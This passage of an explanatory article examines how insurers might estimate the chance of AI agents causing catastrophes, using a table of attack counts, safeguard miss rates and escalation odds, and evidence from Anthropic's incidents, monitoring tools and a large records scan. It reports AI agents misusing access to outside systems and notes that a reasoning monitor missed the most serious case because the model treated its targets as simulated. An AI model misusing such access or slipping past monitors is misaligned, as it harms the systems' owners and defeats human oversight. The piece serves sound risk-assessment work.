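| Share of attacks that safeguards miss | 1 in 3 | Replays of real incidents |
| Share of missed attacks that become catastrophes | Between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000 | Mostly judgment |

The first three steps give 10,000 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 1,000 missed attacks a year. Multiplying by the last step gives between one catastrophe every 1,000 years and one every 10 years. That hundredfold range comes entirely from the last step.

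Measuring exposure can improve the first figure. AI companies know how much customers use their models and could share this with insurers, as some drivers let motor insurers record their journeys. The companies would have to count the uses that give an agent access to outside systems and a reason to misuse that access. Total use is not enough, because most of it is for tasks in which an attack would make no sense.

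Capability tests can rule some scenarios out. If a model can't carry out an attack even after testers have removed its safeguards, its use adds almost nothing to the first line of the table. The UK institute switches safeguards off in its tests to find the most a model can do. A model that can carry out an attack in a test might still never do so in practice, so these tests are better at showing that a harm is possible than how often it will happen.

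Near misses provide evidence about behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic ran its monitoring tools on the records of its three main incidents. The safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and a tool that limits what agents may do without approval would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A designer working only from invented scenarios might have missed that weakness. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, so the "1 in 3" in the table could easily be several times too high or too low.

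Near misses are also more informative when somebody has searched for them. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records, used a model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar severity. This is better evidence that there were no others than a lack of news reports would be, because Anthropic was looking for them and knew how many records it had covered. It is not conclusive, since the first search had missed one of the four incidents. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's records and staff.

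None of this evidence settles the last line of the table. All four of Anthropic's incidents ended without a catastrophe, which at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is compatible with any chance of escalation up to about 53 per cent. Nobody thinks the chance is anywhere near that high, but that judgement comes from what investigators know about the incidents, not from how many there were. Even 1,000 missed attacks without a catastrophe would only lower the limit to 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times the highest value in the table.

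An insurer must therefore judge how damage would spread, how quickly people would respond, and whether several failures would happen together. It can draw on past cyberattacks and power cuts, though an AI system might act faster than the people or software that caused those events. Insurers have sometimes made such judgments well, as their early estimates for nuclear reactors suggest. If an insurer publishes each estimate separately, engineers can challenge the ones they know something about, and later test results can replace them one at a time.

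The breakdown covers only scenarios that someone has thought of. Actuaries can make a rough allowance for other scenarios by counting past surprises over several decades, but the AI systems of most concern date from 2026. Any similar allowance for AI therefore has to be based on how often surprises occurred with other technologies.
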